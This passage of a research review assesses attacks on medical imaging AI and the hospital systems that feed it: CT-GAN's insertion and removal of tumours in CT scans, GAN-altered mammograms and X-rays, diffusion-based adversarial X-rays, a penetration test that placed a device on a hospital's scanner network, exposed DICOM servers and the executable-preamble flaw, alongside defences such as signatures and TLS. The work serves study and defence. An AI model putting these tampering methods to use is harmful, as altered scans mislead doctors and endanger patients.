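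An adversarial patch avoids some of these problems. It doesn't depend on changes of a single grey level, and Finlayson and colleagues point out that someone could introduce it before the machine captures the image, so a digital fingerprint taken at capture would certify the altered version. Their example was a patch on the lens of a retinal camera. An X-ray version would have to be an object in the beam, which any radiologist would see. Patches are more plausible where no person looks at the image, such as in an insurer's automated check.

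The hardest requirement for an attack with small perturbations is access, because the attacker must be able to change a particular patient's file between the scanner and the model, and must have either the model or a good substitute for it. Insiders who might cheat on insurance claims or drug trials already have this access. Standardized imaging makes the rest of the attack easier. Finlayson and colleagues note that X-ray departments control position and exposure, so a perturbation need not survive the changes in light and angle that affect one on a road sign. In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, Finlayson, Bowers and Ito (2019) suggested that regulators test devices for resilience to such attacks during review.

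An outsider who had broken into a hospital network would have less reason to use small pixel changes, because with write access to the files they could alter the model's output directly or change the scan so that it misleads the radiologist too. Bortsova and colleagues thought in 2021 that small perturbations were the more likely threat, because signs of disease were hard to add or remove convincingly. Image generators have weakened that argument. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) uses one to search for altered X-rays that fool a classifier and still look plausible.

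## Scans altered by generative models

Generative models can change what a radiologist sees in a scan, whereas small perturbations leave it looking the same. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) trained generative models to add signs of lung cancer to CT scans of people without it and to remove them from scans of patients who had it. Three radiologists and a cancer-screening AI then read the altered scans.

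### How CT-GAN works

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that train against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Both improve until the generator's images are hard to distinguish from real ones. CT-GAN uses in-painting, in which the generator receives an image with a hole in it and fills the hole to match its surroundings.

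A chest CT can contain 157 million voxels, far more than a GAN of the time could handle. CT-GAN therefore works on a small cube, 32 voxels per side, and blanks out a smaller cube in the middle for one of two generators to fill. Mirsky and colleagues trained the first generator only on cubes with nodules 10 to 16 mm across, large enough to suggest cancer, so it fills every hole with a large nodule. They trained the second on cubes with harmless nodules under 3 mm, so it replaces a tumour with nearly normal lung. Both generators take the tissue around the hole as input, so a false nodule can attach to a nearby airway or the lung wall, as real ones often do. The program then adds noise that matches the rest of the scan and puts the cube back.

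None of this took unusual resources. The training data came from a free public collection of 888 scans, which contained only 169 nodules of the right size. The researchers turned these into 11,323 examples by flipping, shifting and rotating them. Each GAN trained for 26 hours on one graphics card.

To test whether an attacker needs a GAN, the researchers also had a program paste ready-made tumours into ten healthy scans. One of the radiologists identified all ten as fake, but also labelled three of ten genuine scans fake. The signs of pasting were cut-off airways and mismatched noise.

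### What the radiologists and the AI saw

The three radiologists had two, five and seven years of experience. In the first trial they diagnosed 80 complete scans without knowing that some were altered: 30 with cancer added, 30 with cancer removed, 10 genuine scans with cancer and 10 genuine scans without it. In the second trial the researchers explained the attack and gave them 20 more scans, five of each kind. The AI was the model that won a million-dollar lung cancer competition in 2017.

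| Altered scans misdiagnosed | Cancer added | Cancer removed |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, before the warning | 99% | 94% |
| Radiologists, after the warning | 60% | 87% |
| Screening AI | 100% | 100% |

Two of the paper's figures for removed cancer don't match its patient-by-patient results, which show that the radiologists misdiagnosed 81 of 90 such scans (90%) and the AI misdiagnosed 26 of 30. The attack still succeeded nearly every time, but the often repeated claim that it always fooled the AI is true only of added cancers.

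The radiologists read the genuine scans in the first trial accurately, clearing every healthy patient and missing only one cancer. They agreed that a third of the false cancers required immediate surgery or biopsy and that all of them required follow-up.

Warning the radiologists helped them detect added cancers but hardly helped them detect removed ones, perhaps because a removed tumour leaves nothing suspicious to examine. There were only five scans of each kind, so each figure after the warning is based on just 15 readings. The radiologists also mistook genuine findings for false ones and had little confidence in their answers, so Mirsky and colleagues doubted that a radiologist who suspected tampering would report it. In a hospital, a radiologist may have an earlier scan for comparison, which would make the sudden disappearance of a large nodule harder to explain.

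### The hospital penetration test

Mirsky and colleagues also ran a penetration test, with a hospital's permission, to see whether an attacker could access its scans. One night, they waited for cleaners to open the doors, then went into the CT room and connected a small computer between the scanner's workstation and the PACS network. This took 30 seconds. They could then control the device wirelessly from the waiting room, about 20 metres away.

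The researchers scanned a medical dummy, and their device intercepted the images. The hospital's system sent one copy unencrypted to a web viewer and another to the PACS over a connection that should have encrypted it but left its contents readable. Within ten minutes, the device had also collected the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff members. The PACS supplier, which had over 2,000 installations worldwide, told the researchers that its hospitals did not encrypt this traffic because doing so was "not common practice".

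This test provides evidence from a working hospital network, which the experiments with small perturbations did not. However, it covered only one hospital, and the radiologists in the reader study diagnosed scans from the public collection rather than scans altered on their way through the hospital.

### Altered mammograms

*A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (2021) tested the same idea on mammograms. Researchers in Pittsburgh trained one GAN to make normal mammograms look cancerous and another to do the reverse. They gave the altered images to a classifier they had built themselves. It had correctly classified 363 of the original test images, and altering them changed its answer on 251 (69.1%). The attack succeeded more often at hiding cancer (42 of 44 cancers) than at adding it (209 of 319 normal images).

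The researchers also scored the classifier using each altered image's intended appearance, cancerous or normal, as the correct answer. By that standard, it separated fake cancers from fake normals with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.82 for genuine mammograms. The fakes may have shown clear signs of disease or health that the classifier recognized. But the GANs' discriminators started out as copies of this classifier, so the generators may instead have learned to exaggerate whatever features it relied on. The study can't show which explanation is right, because the radiologists who viewed the fakes judged only whether they were real and did not diagnose them.

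Five radiologists who specialize in breast imaging each viewed 436 mammograms, half of them altered. They then studied 100 pairs, each showing a real image beside its altered version, and judged a new set of 440.

| Reader (years of experience) | Fakes identified, before training | Fakes identified, after | Real images accepted, before training | Real images accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
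| 1 (14) | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 2 (13) | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 3 (12) | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 4 (7) | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| 5 (under 1) | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

Training clearly helped only Reader 3. Reader 2 found more fakes afterwards but also rejected half of the real images, and Reader 5 got worse at finding fakes. Reader 4 did best throughout, but even Reader 4 would be hard to use as a safeguard, because almost no images in a clinic would be fake, whereas half of the study's images were. A radiologist who wrongly rejects 6% of real images would raise about 600 false alarms in 10,000 real mammograms.

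The researchers shrank the mammograms to roughly half their original width and height to keep the GANs stable. At an even lower resolution, Reader 1 spotted 61% of the fakes, up from 29%, while Reader 2 spotted fewer.

### Keeping a false disease consistent

One convincing scan may not be enough, because a patient with a suspicious finding returns for more scans. In *Jekyll*, Mangaokar, Pu and colleagues (2021) tried to make a false disease develop believably from one visit to the next. Their GAN redraws a whole chest X-ray. One part of the training loss rewards signs of the chosen disease, and another rewards keeping the features that identify the patient, such as the shape of the ribs. For pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, separate classifiers found the disease in 95.7% of the altered X-rays and matched 94.4% to the right patient.

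To imitate progression, Mangaokar and colleagues blended the original X-ray with its diseased version in different proportions:

I = α · I_diseased + (1 − α) · I_original

Raising α from 0.25 to 0.5 and then 0.75 made a normal heart appear to enlarge in stages. A doctor who reviewed several of these sequences found them plausible. But each sequence came from a single X-ray, and the study did not test the attack across real visits. At a follow-up visit, the patient would stand and breathe slightly differently, and the attacker would have to add matching disease to a new image.

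Three hospital doctors, none of them a radiologist, also judged 50 X-rays with a falsely enlarged heart. At least two of the three saw the disease in 80% of these, compared with 88% of genuine cases. When asked to separate real X-rays from fakes, the doctors averaged 50.3% accuracy, about the same as guessing. The researchers had picked fakes that a classifier already rated as clearly diseased, so an attacker's typical output might be less convincing.

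### When the AI is right about a false image

The CT-GAN paper describes the attack as effective against machine learning as well as radiologists. But the screening AI reported cancer in scans where experienced doctors also saw it, and a better model would have done the same. Whether a wrong answer is the model's fault depends on whether the attack changed the visible evidence.

| | AI's answer stays the same | AI's answer changes |
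|---|---|---|
| Doctor's reading stays the same | The model withstood the attack | The model is not robust |
| Doctor's reading changes | The model overlooked a visible change | The model correctly described a false image |

The bottom right-hand case is a failure of image integrity, in which somebody changed the scan and nothing detected the change. It includes the cancers that CT-GAN added and most of those it removed.

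Adversarial training keeps the original label, which is right only when the alteration doesn't affect the diagnosis. For CT-GAN, that would mean showing the model a lung with a large, realistic tumour and labelling it healthy. A model trained this way might start to miss real tumours. The sensible defence is to verify that the file is the one the scanner produced, for example with a digital signature.

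An attack shows a weakness in the model only if the alteration leaves the correct diagnosis unchanged. Some recent attacks use generative models to try to meet that condition.

### A diffusion attack on chest X-rays

*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) describes an attack that rebuilds an X-ray so that it still looks like the original but the classifier mislabels it. The attack uses Stable Diffusion, a model that produces images by removing noise step by step, guided by a text caption. The attack is white-box because it needs the classifier's gradients.

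The attack first compresses the X-ray into a smaller set of numbers, z₀, and mixes in random noise ε:

z_t = √α_t · z₀ + √(1 − α_t) · ε

The value of α_t sets how much of the original remains. The diffusion model then looks at the noisy version and a caption, and estimates the noise as ε̂. Subtracting that estimate gives a reconstruction, ẑ₀, which a decoder turns back into an X-ray. Rearranging the equations shows how far the reconstruction is from the original:

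ẑ₀ = z₀ + √((1 − α_t) / α_t) · (ε − ε̂)

If the model estimated the noise perfectly, it would reproduce the original X-ray exactly. Any error in the estimate changes the X-ray, and the caption influences that error, so the attacker can alter the image by altering the caption.

The caption is a short description of a chest X-ray that includes an invented word. A text encoder converts the caption into numbers that guide the diffusion model. After each reconstruction, the classifier scores the new X-ray. The attack works backwards from that score to adjust the text encoder so that the classifier becomes more wrong, leaving the diffusion model and the classifier unchanged. After many rounds, the attack keeps the successful image that is closest to the original.

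The researchers attacked three types of classifier on two tasks. The binary task was to detect atelectasis, the partial collapse of a lung. In the multi-disease task, the classifier scored 15 conditions, and an attack succeeded if the classifier missed every disease in the original label. PGD was one of the comparison attacks.

| AUROC | Unaltered | PGD | Diffusion attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis, DenseNet | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
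| Atelectasis, ResNet | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Atelectasis, EfficientNet | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| Multi-disease, DenseNet | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Multi-disease, ResNet | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Multi-disease, EfficientNet | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

The diffusion attack harmed the classifiers most in every row, and its images were also closest to the originals by the usual similarity scores. These results don't clearly show that it is a stronger attack than PGD, because the PGD attack used for comparison was probably poorly tuned. Here PGD hardly affected two of the three atelectasis classifiers, whereas Finlayson and colleagues' white-box PGD reduced a chest X-ray classifier's AUROC to 0.

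The study also lacks a control in which X-rays went through the same reconstruction with an ordinary caption. Some of the drop may come from the reconstruction alone, since compressing and rebuilding an X-ray loses detail. But lost detail would push AUROC toward 0.5, so it can't explain values like 0.39, where the classifier tends to rank healthy images above diseased ones.

The researchers tried four defences, apparently on the multi-disease EfficientNet. Smoothing the image raised the model's AUROC under attack from 0.444 to 0.458, and JPEG compression raised it to 0.465. Adversarial training raised it further, to 0.494 when half the training samples were adversarial and 0.536 when three-quarters were. All these scores are far below the model's 0.799 on unaltered images. The researchers suggest that filters fail because the diffusion attack doesn't add fine, grainy noise that smoothing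 could remove. The experiment gives that explanation little support, because the same filters hardly helped against PGD either.

They do not report recalculating the attack against the retrained classifier. An attacker who did so might push the AUROC back down.

### What the changed readings mean

The researchers also had a clinician, apparently just one, read the altered X-rays. The clinician's interpretation stayed the same for 95.9% of the images in the atelectasis task, which is good evidence that the attack exposes a real weakness in those classifiers. In the multi-disease task, it stayed the same for only 73.8%.

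The other 26.2% are a problem for the headline result. If the clinician saw a different disease in the altered image, the classifier may have been right to change its answer, but that answer counts as a mistake in the AUROC of 0.44 to 0.49. The paper doesn't report how often the classifier's new answer agreed with the clinician's new reading, so it's unclear how much of the drop to discount. The defence, adversarial training, also gave each altered image its original label, so some labels were wrong if the disease had visibly changed. That could be part of why training helped so little.

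The attack may also have changed the diagnosis less often than 26.2% suggests. Doctors don't always read the same X-ray the same way twice, and 15 conditions give them many chances to differ. Suppose a clinician who reads an unaltered X-ray twice has a 2% chance of changing each answer, independently of the others. The chance of at least one change is then

1 − 0.98¹⁵ ≈ 26%.

Conditions are not independent, and the paper does not explain what counted as a change. Still, the calculation shows that ordinary inconsistency could produce a figure of this size. A second reading of the unaltered X-rays would have shown how much of the 26.2% came from the attack. The researchers could then have recalculated the AUROC on only the images whose reading had not changed.

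The atelectasis result is reasonably secure, though it needs more readers. The multi-disease result probably mixes model failures with images whose diagnosis really changed.

### Edited reports and ordinary processing

Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025), in *CoRPA*, started from the written report instead of the image. They changed some of the clinical signs mentioned in a report, such as fluid around a lung, and rewrote the report to match. A diffusion model then generated a new chest X-ray from the edited text. They made 14,360 X-rays this way and tested seven types of classifier on them.

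Some edits replaced one sign of a disease with another sign of the same disease, so the correct diagnosis did not change. The classifiers got 47.3% of these X-rays wrong. Other edits added a second disease, and these attacks succeeded 88.2% of the time. Rafferty and colleagues conclude that models can resist standard attacks and still be vulnerable to clinically realistic ones.

The 88.2% figure is weak evidence about robustness. Adding a disease changes the visible evidence, and the researchers counted an answer as correct only if the old and new labels were the classifier's top two. Nearly half of the X-rays came from reports of healthy patients. Taken literally, the rule requires a classifier to rank "healthy" in its top two for these X-rays, even after they have been altered and are supposed to show a disease.

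The 47.3% figure is more relevant, but it has no baseline because the researchers did not test the classifiers on X-rays generated from unedited reports. The classifiers were mediocre on real X-rays, so some of those errors would have happened anyway. Also, no radiologist checked that the generated images showed what the edited reports described. *CoRPA* is more useful as a source of hard test cases than as an example of a realistic attack, since it generates an image of a new chest instead of altering the patient's own X-ray.

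Chen and colleagues used no image generator in *CoDA*, but they too wanted changes that would look plausible in a hospital. They tested each processing step alone, and changing the window and contrast reduced the accuracy of a model called BioMed-CLIP on chest X-rays the most, from 64% to 33%. Shading alone reduced it to 61%, and resizing and compression to 60.5%. All three steps together reduced it to 24.5%. The pattern for this model was similar on brain MRI. On abdominal CT, the models they tested were little better than guessing even before the attack, so those results have little bearing on a product that works.

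No radiologist read these images either. Chen and colleagues relied on their similarity limit, which they applied both to the whole image and to the body without its background. A high similarity score can't show that the finding behind a diagnosis is still visible. A nodule 20 pixels across covers about 0.1% of a 512 × 512 image, so erasing it would lower the average similarity by well under 0.01. Changing the window can make a hazy nodule disappear, so some of the models' "errors" may have been accurate descriptions of the altered images.

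| Attack | What it changes | Access to the model | Check that the diagnosis survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-guided diffusion | Rebuilds the X-ray under an optimized caption | Full access | Clinician's reading unchanged for 95.9% (binary) and 73.8% (multi-disease) |
| *CoRPA* | Generates a new X-ray from an edited report | None | None |
| *CoDA* | Shading, display settings, resizing and compression | Repeated queries | Similarity score only |

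Chen and colleagues also tried to repair a model by adding a small trainable layer and training it on unaltered images. The better version used a second model to guide the training. Accuracy on the altered images improved but generally stayed below its original level. They tested the repaired model on altered images saved earlier and did not attack it again.

### Can people or software spot a synthetic scan?

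Studies from 2025 and 2026 disagree about how well radiologists recognize synthetic X-rays. In *Eyes Tell the Truth* (2025), radiologists correctly identified 86% of real chest X-rays and 74% of synthetic ones, and 96.7% of all images when they voted as a group. In *Perceptual Evaluation of GANs and Diffusion Models for Generating X-rays* (2025), they declined to choose in about two-fifths of cases and were right only 50.4% of the time when they did choose. Some kinds of image in that study were still easy to spot, with 80% correct for one group. The quality of the generator seems to matter a great deal, and the way researchers ask the question may too.

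Radiologists at work aren't looking for fakes. A study in *Radiology*, led by Mickael Tordjman of the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, tested whether they would notice them. It involved 17 radiologists from six countries and two sets of images, one with fakes by ChatGPT's GPT-4o model and one with fakes by RoentGen, a chest X-ray generator from Stanford, according to AuntMinnie's *Can you spot a ‘deepfake’ x-ray?*. Only seven of the 17 noticed on their own that some images were synthetic, according to ReachMD's *Radiologists Miss Deepfake Radiographs in Reader Study* (2026). Once they knew, they told real images from fake ones with 75% accuracy in the GPT-4o set and 70% in the RoentGen set. More experienced radiologists did no better. JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot* reports that radiologists diagnosed real and fake images equally accurately, at about 92%. GPT-4o is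 now several generations old, so fakes from a current image generator might be harder to catch.

In *SurgRFO* (2026), radiologists rated synthetic X-rays of surgical objects left inside patients about the same in quality as real X-rays, but they could tell the two apart moderately well when asked to.

All of these studies used wholly synthetic images, so a reader could find a mistake anywhere in the picture. The clues in Tordjman's study included overly symmetrical bodies, uniform noise and bones that were too smooth. CT-GAN would leave few such clues, because it replaces a cube of roughly 1/5,000 of a large chest CT and the rest comes from a real patient. Radiologists would therefore probably be worse at detecting a local edit than they were at detecting the images in these studies.

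Software hasn't been reliably better. In Tordjman's study, GPT-4o reached 85% accuracy on the set that contained its own fakes and GPT-5 reached 83%, but two other general-purpose models reached only 59% and 56%. Chen and colleagues asked AI models whether *CoDA*'s images were technically authentic. Commercial models did fairly well on unaltered images but made confident mistakes on altered ones, and specialized medical models scored 0% on the altered ones. The altered images were real scans with changed shading or contrast, so this task differed from spotting a wholly generated X-ray.

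Purpose-built detectors can be very accurate on fakes like those they trained on. Mangaokar and colleagues trained a detector called MesoNet on real X-rays and fakes from their own GAN, and it classified 99.4% of test images correctly. They then changed how the GAN trained by adding a second discriminator that judged the image as a whole. The same detector caught only 6% of the new fakes, and its overall accuracy fell to 56.8%. The researchers describe this as an attack without access to the detector, but they tried several changes and chose the one that evaded it. That would be harder for an attacker who could not check the results. They did not retrain the detector on the new fakes, so the test does not show whether retraining would help a defender detect them.

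Other detectors need no examples of fakes. One looks for breaks in the noise pattern that a camera's sensor leaves in every picture. Mirsky and colleagues tried such a method on their altered CT scans, but it did not work without adaptation because computing CT slices from the scanner's measurements changes the noise.

RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* reports proposals to embed invisible marks in genuine images and sign them cryptographically when they are captured. Tordjman expects synthetic CT and MRI scans to come next and wants detection tools and teaching collections ready before then.

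## Access to DICOM files and checks on their integrity

An altered scan can mislead a hospital only if somebody gets it into the hospital's files. Mirsky and colleagues walked into a hospital to reach its scans, but some DICOM servers accept connections from the internet. Two studies from July 2026 counted such servers: *Is That Really My X-Ray?*, by a team at the Technical University of Denmark, and *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale*, by a German team.

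### Two searches of the internet

Both teams contacted IPv4 addresses worldwide and asked any machine that answered to open a DICOM connection. If the machine accepted, they sent it a C-ECHO, a test message that requests only a reply. The Danish team stopped there for ethical reasons. It had supplied no password, so a reply showed that the server had accepted a command from an unknown sender. The team presumed that such a server would also release patient data.

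The German team also asked each server for a single patient record. It looked only at the code showing whether the request had succeeded, and kept no patient data.

| | *Is That Really My X-Ray?* | *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale* |
|---|---|---|
| Main scan | January 2026 | October 2025 |
| Apparent DICOM systems | 6,646 hosts | 9,141 services on 8,169 hosts |
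| Removed as decoys or noise | 2,625 hosts | None |
| Answered a C-ECHO without a password | 3,979 hosts | 4,500 services |
| Released a patient record | Not tested | 1,780 services on 1,129 hosts |
| Accepted a new or altered scan | Not tested | Not tested |

A response to a C-ECHO test message is a poor indicator of whether a server exposes patient data. In the German scan, 4,500 services answered the message but only 1,780 released a record. The Danish total of 3,979 counts servers that respond to unknown senders, so the number that would release scans is probably much lower.

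Neither team tried to upload or replace a scan, which an attacker would have to do to mislead an AI model. The closest evidence comes from four PACS servers and two image viewers that the Danish team installed on its own computer. As installed, all six let any program that completed the opening exchange use the full range of DICOM commands, including the one that stores new files. None encrypted DICOM connections or required a password for them. The team had switched off the computer's firewall, and some products needed further changes before they would accept remote connections. A hospital would therefore have to make a mistake, though an easy one, before strangers could reach a server like these.

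### Real servers and decoys

Some of the machines that answer are honeypots, decoys that security researchers set up to record attacks. The Danish team rejected 1,419 machines because they offered DICOM on more than three of the five network ports it scanned, which real systems rarely do. It rejected another 1,194 because their replies left out a software identifier that the standard requires. It also rejected a few dozen that copied parts of its message back or replied in an unexpected format. Together these rules cut the apparent number of DICOM systems by 39%.

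A missing identifier is fairly weak evidence of a decoy, and none of those 1,194 machines matched any other rule. The researchers found the same omission in Dicompot, a honeypot program, and in none of the image viewers they tested, but they acknowledge that it may not be unique to Dicompot. Some of the 1,194 machines could be real servers running badly written software, in which case the count of 3,979 is too low.

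The German team could not tell honeypots, test systems and working hospital servers apart. When it wrote to the operators of the systems it had found, 26 people answered its questionnaire, and 13 of them volunteered that their system was a honeypot. People who run honeypots may be more likely to reply, so this doesn't mean that half of the systems were fake. But the Danish team's main sign of a honeypot was several DICOM services at one address, and the 1,780 services that released records to the German team ran on 1,129 hosts. That is about 1.6 per host, compared with 1.1 for all the DICOM systems in the scan, so a fair number of the leaks the German team found may have come from honeypots holding invented patient records.

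Few of the remaining servers clearly belong to hospitals. The Danish team traced five addresses to hospitals and several more to clinics. It matched 256 of the 3,979 servers to a known PACS product, and most of the others used open-source DICOM software that developers build into printers, imaging devices and custom servers. The team rejects the idea that these are mostly research machines with test data, citing a study by Yazdanmehr in which 3,806 servers exposed over 16 million personal records. The reply is reasonable, but the team also criticizes Yazdanmehr for not explaining how the study excluded honeypots.

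Warnings to operators had little effect. The German team sent warnings about 5,806 hosts, and four weeks later the number of DICOM hosts on the internet had fallen by 1.64%. In the Danish study, about half of the servers found in January were unreachable by April, before any warnings went out. The researchers attributed this mainly to temporary installations and changing addresses. One of the vendors they contacted filed the report as spam, and most were sceptical or blamed customers for setting up the products incorrectly.

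Both teams also ran honeypots to see who was looking for DICOM servers. The German one received 3,425 DICOM requests in nine months, about 12% of them searches for patient records. Some came from commercial services that map the internet and others from addresses the team could not identify. The Danish team ran two honeypots for 324 days and counted 15 attempts to list every patient, 12 of them from an academic institution that describes its network scanning as harmless. Neither team reports anyone trying to plant a medical scan. Their honeypots were not well suited to catching such an attempt, since the German one sent only fixed replies and an experienced attacker could have recognized the Danish ones as fake.

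### What the protocol leaves open

When two DICOM devices connect, each gives an "application entity title", a name of up to 16 characters meant for directing traffic rather than proving identity. Many servers refuse connections that use the wrong name. This caused 3,355 of the 3,777 failed connections in the German study, so the names do keep out casual visitors. But devices send them unencrypted, manufacturers often print the default names in public manuals, and any device can use any name.

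DICOM also supports user login, with a username and password or a token from a separate sign-in service, but the standard lets servers ignore it. Until 2004, a workstation could not even tell the PACS which user was requesting an image (Eichelberg, Kleber and Kämmerer, 2020, *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging*). The standard also does not require separate permissions for different commands. A server that accepts a harmless test message from a device may therefore accept a new CT scan from it too, and is not required to check where the pixels came from.

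Encryption would make interference much harder. TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol that protects most websites, encrypts data in transit, detects changes to them and can verify the identity of both machines. DICOM has supported TLS since about 2000, but according to DICOM's *Security*, the standard "merely facilitates the use of encryption but does not mandate it", leaving the choice to vendors and hospitals.

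Only 4.6% of the DICOM systems in the German scan offered TLS. More than a quarter of those used versions 1.0 or 1.1, which are outdated, and about a third used weak encryption methods. The scan covered only systems exposed to the internet, so these figures may make hospitals in general look worse than they are. For systems inside hospitals, the evidence is expert opinion. Benoît Desjardins, a radiologist who specializes in cybersecurity, says in Healthcare Innovation's *Imaging Systems Vulnerable to Cyberattack* that most systems include TLS but do not always use it. Eichelberg and colleagues wrote in 2020 that very few scanners supported encryption at all. Both could be right, because a PACS is easier to update than a scanner.

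Hospitals have a legitimate reason to hesitate to use TLS. It relies on certificates that expire, and the German team points out that an expired certificate can cut the connection between medical devices while staff are treating patients. The team suggests that encryption inside a hospital may not always be worth that risk. This is reasonable for a well-isolated network, but the intruder in Mirsky and colleagues' test was already inside the hospital's network.

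TLS protects a scan only while it travels between two machines. Once the file reaches the PACS, anyone with write access can change it. HL7 messages, which carry the patient's history, are also vulnerable. The German team found 917 HL7 services on the internet, and none used real authentication. The team did not try to alter any records but assumes that an attacker could do so on almost all of these services.

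### An image file that is also a program

In 2019 Markel Picado Ortiz, a researcher at the security company Cylera, showed that a valid DICOM image can also be a working Windows program. The flaw (CVE-2019-11687) arises from the preamble, the first 128 bytes of a DICOM file, which the standard leaves free so that other software, such as TIFF viewers, can open the same file. DICOM software skips these bytes, so the scan opens normally even if they make the operating system treat the file as a program.

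Opening the scan in a viewer does not run the program. DICOM (2019), the organization behind the standard, described two ways an attack might work. Someone could trick a user into running the file, or a second intruder who knows about the hidden program could start it. CISA's *DICOM Standard in Medical Devices*, an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, also classifies the flaw as needing local access. The flaw still has a severity score of 7.8 out of 10 in Aqua Security's *CVE-2019-11687* (2019), a catalogue entry that now covers Linux programs as well. Hospitals often set their antivirus software to ignore medical images, which adds to the danger.

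The flaw threatens the computer that stores the file, not the AI model's analysis of the scan. A model receives the pixels and perhaps some header fields, but not the preamble, so it gives the same result for two copies of a chest CT that differ only in their preambles. The program could affect a diagnosis only after someone had run it, by altering other scans or the model's output, and any other malicious software on that computer could do the same.

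The DICOM network protocol does not transmit the preamble, so sending a file from a scanner to a PACS in the usual way removes the threat. CDs, memory sticks and DICOM's newer web services keep the preamble. DICOM (2019) drafted a correction to the standard, which became final in January 2020. It suggests but does not require that software check the preamble for known safe content or erase it, and it requires manufacturers to document what their products do. Erasing the preamble is the simplest fix, but it stops other software from opening files that use the space legitimately.

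### How a digital signature works

A digital signature stays with the file, so it can reveal changes made in storage as well as in transit. DICOM introduced signatures in 2001. The device that signs an image first selects the data to protect. For a signature by the device that created the image, DICOM (2024) sets a minimum that includes the pixels, details of the equipment, and the identifiers of the image, series and study. The device puts these data, d, through a hash function H, which condenses them into a short fingerprint:

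h = H(d)

Changing even one pixel produces a different fingerprint. The device then encrypts the fingerprint with its private key, a secret number that nobody else should have, to make the signature s:

s = E(h, private key)

The signature goes into the DICOM header with a certificate that names the signer and contains the matching public key. A PACS or AI tool that receives the file uses the public key to recover h from s. It also calculates the fingerprint of the data it actually received, d′, and checks whether

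H(d′) = h.

If the two match, the signed data have not changed since the holder of the private key signed them. The receiver must also check that the certificate comes from someone the hospital trusts, because anyone can create a pair of keys and sign a fake.

An image fails this check whether an attacker has altered it by one grey level or added a false tumour. Knowing how the check works does not help an attacker pass it. They would need to steal the private key or exploit a weak hash function. The current edition of the standard, DICOM (2026), still permits the MD5 hash function, although it includes a note that MD5's inventors advise against using it.

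An attacker can alter a scan more easily before it is digitally signed than afterwards. If malicious software on the scanner adds a tumour, the scanner signs the false image and every later signature check succeeds. The risk is greater when a separate device signs the images. Eichelberg and colleagues describe a proposal for older scanners in which a small computer receives each image, signs it and forwards it to the archive. An attacker with access to the cable between the scanner and that computer could change the image and still get a valid signature.

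Images can be signed by people as well as machines. DICOM (2026) defines a signature for the technician or physician who approves an image, which shows that the pixels are the ones they saw. It would catch changes made after approval, but if a false tumour had been added earlier and fooled the radiologist, they would sign the altered image.

A device's signature may also leave part of the header unprotected. The minimum list of fields it must cover does not include the group that holds the patient's name and number. Unless the manufacturer adds those fields, someone could put another patient's name on a scan without breaking the signature. The approval signature is stricter because it must cover any values the technician or physician can verify on the screen.

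An attacker can also delete the signature. Eichelberg and colleagues point out that this works wherever signed and unsigned images are both in use, because the receiver has no reason to suspect an unsigned image. A hospital could prevent this attack by listing the scanners that sign and rejecting unsigned files labelled as coming from them.

Watermarks, which hide a code in the pixels, are harder to remove. But they degrade the image slightly, no standard for them exists, and the receiver needs a secret that the attacker does not know. Eichelberg and colleagues also worry that an AI model trained on a mixture of marked and unmarked scans might learn to recognize the watermark instead of the disease.

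### Why signatures are rare

Nobody seems to have counted how many scanners sign their images, but the experts agree that few do. Eichelberg and colleagues wrote in 2020 that most scanners could not. Desjardins told Diagnostic Imaging that hospitals cannot use most of DICOM's security features because manufacturers have not built them in. According to Eichelberg and colleagues, hospitals have little reason to ask for signatures while most of their other equipment can't use them, so manufacturers have little reason to offer them. Scanners also stay in service for many years, so even if hospitals started buying ones that sign images, most images would remain unsigned for a long time.

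Managing the keys is harder than making the signatures. Every scanner needs its own private key and certificate, every receiver has to be set up to trust the right certificates, and someone has to renew them all before they expire. In 2020 there was no widely accepted standard for automating this in a PACS network. The 2026 edition of DICOM still leaves each site to decide how to issue, check and distribute certificates. Signatures also become less secure as computers get faster and researchers find flaws in the mathematics. A signature typically lasts a few years, and hospitals may keep scans for much longer. Re-signing a whole archive is impractical. A trusted outside service can record when a signature was made, but that record also expires eventually.

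Legitimate edits also complicate integrity checks. *DICOM header editing, between possibilities and regulatory bounds* (Kuehnel, 2025) gives the example of nuclear medicine researchers who relabel one type of scan as another so that software built for the second type will open it. Fields also disappear or change by accident when files move between manufacturers' systems. If a signature covers one of those fields, the check fails without any attack, and staff who see enough false alarms will learn to ignore them. If the signature leaves the field out, an attacker can change it without failing the check.

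Hospitals often remove patients' identities from scans before sending them to an outside company, which creates the same difficulty. DICOM's instructions for removing identities cover some 350 header fields. If the process replaces an identifier that the scanner signed, the company's AI tool can no longer verify the signature. The hospital could verify the original scan and then sign the edited version itself, but the company would have to trust the hospital's computer as well as the scanner.

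These problems help explain why a group of PACS security experts recommended TLS but, according to Diagnostic Imaging, did not recommend signatures. Putting TLS first was sensible for most hospitals, but TLS alone leaves stored images unprotected, so access to the archive needs strict control.

### What the guidelines ask for

*Protecting Radiology Data and Devices Against Cybersecurity Threats* (Chen, Desjardins and colleagues, 2025) sets out the main professional guidelines in the United States, which come from the American College of Radiology (ACR) and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM). Four of its authors presented them at SIIM's 2026 meeting. The guidelines are meant to replace guidance from 2019, according to AuntMinnie's *White paper endorsed by ACR, SIIM stresses cybersecurity*.

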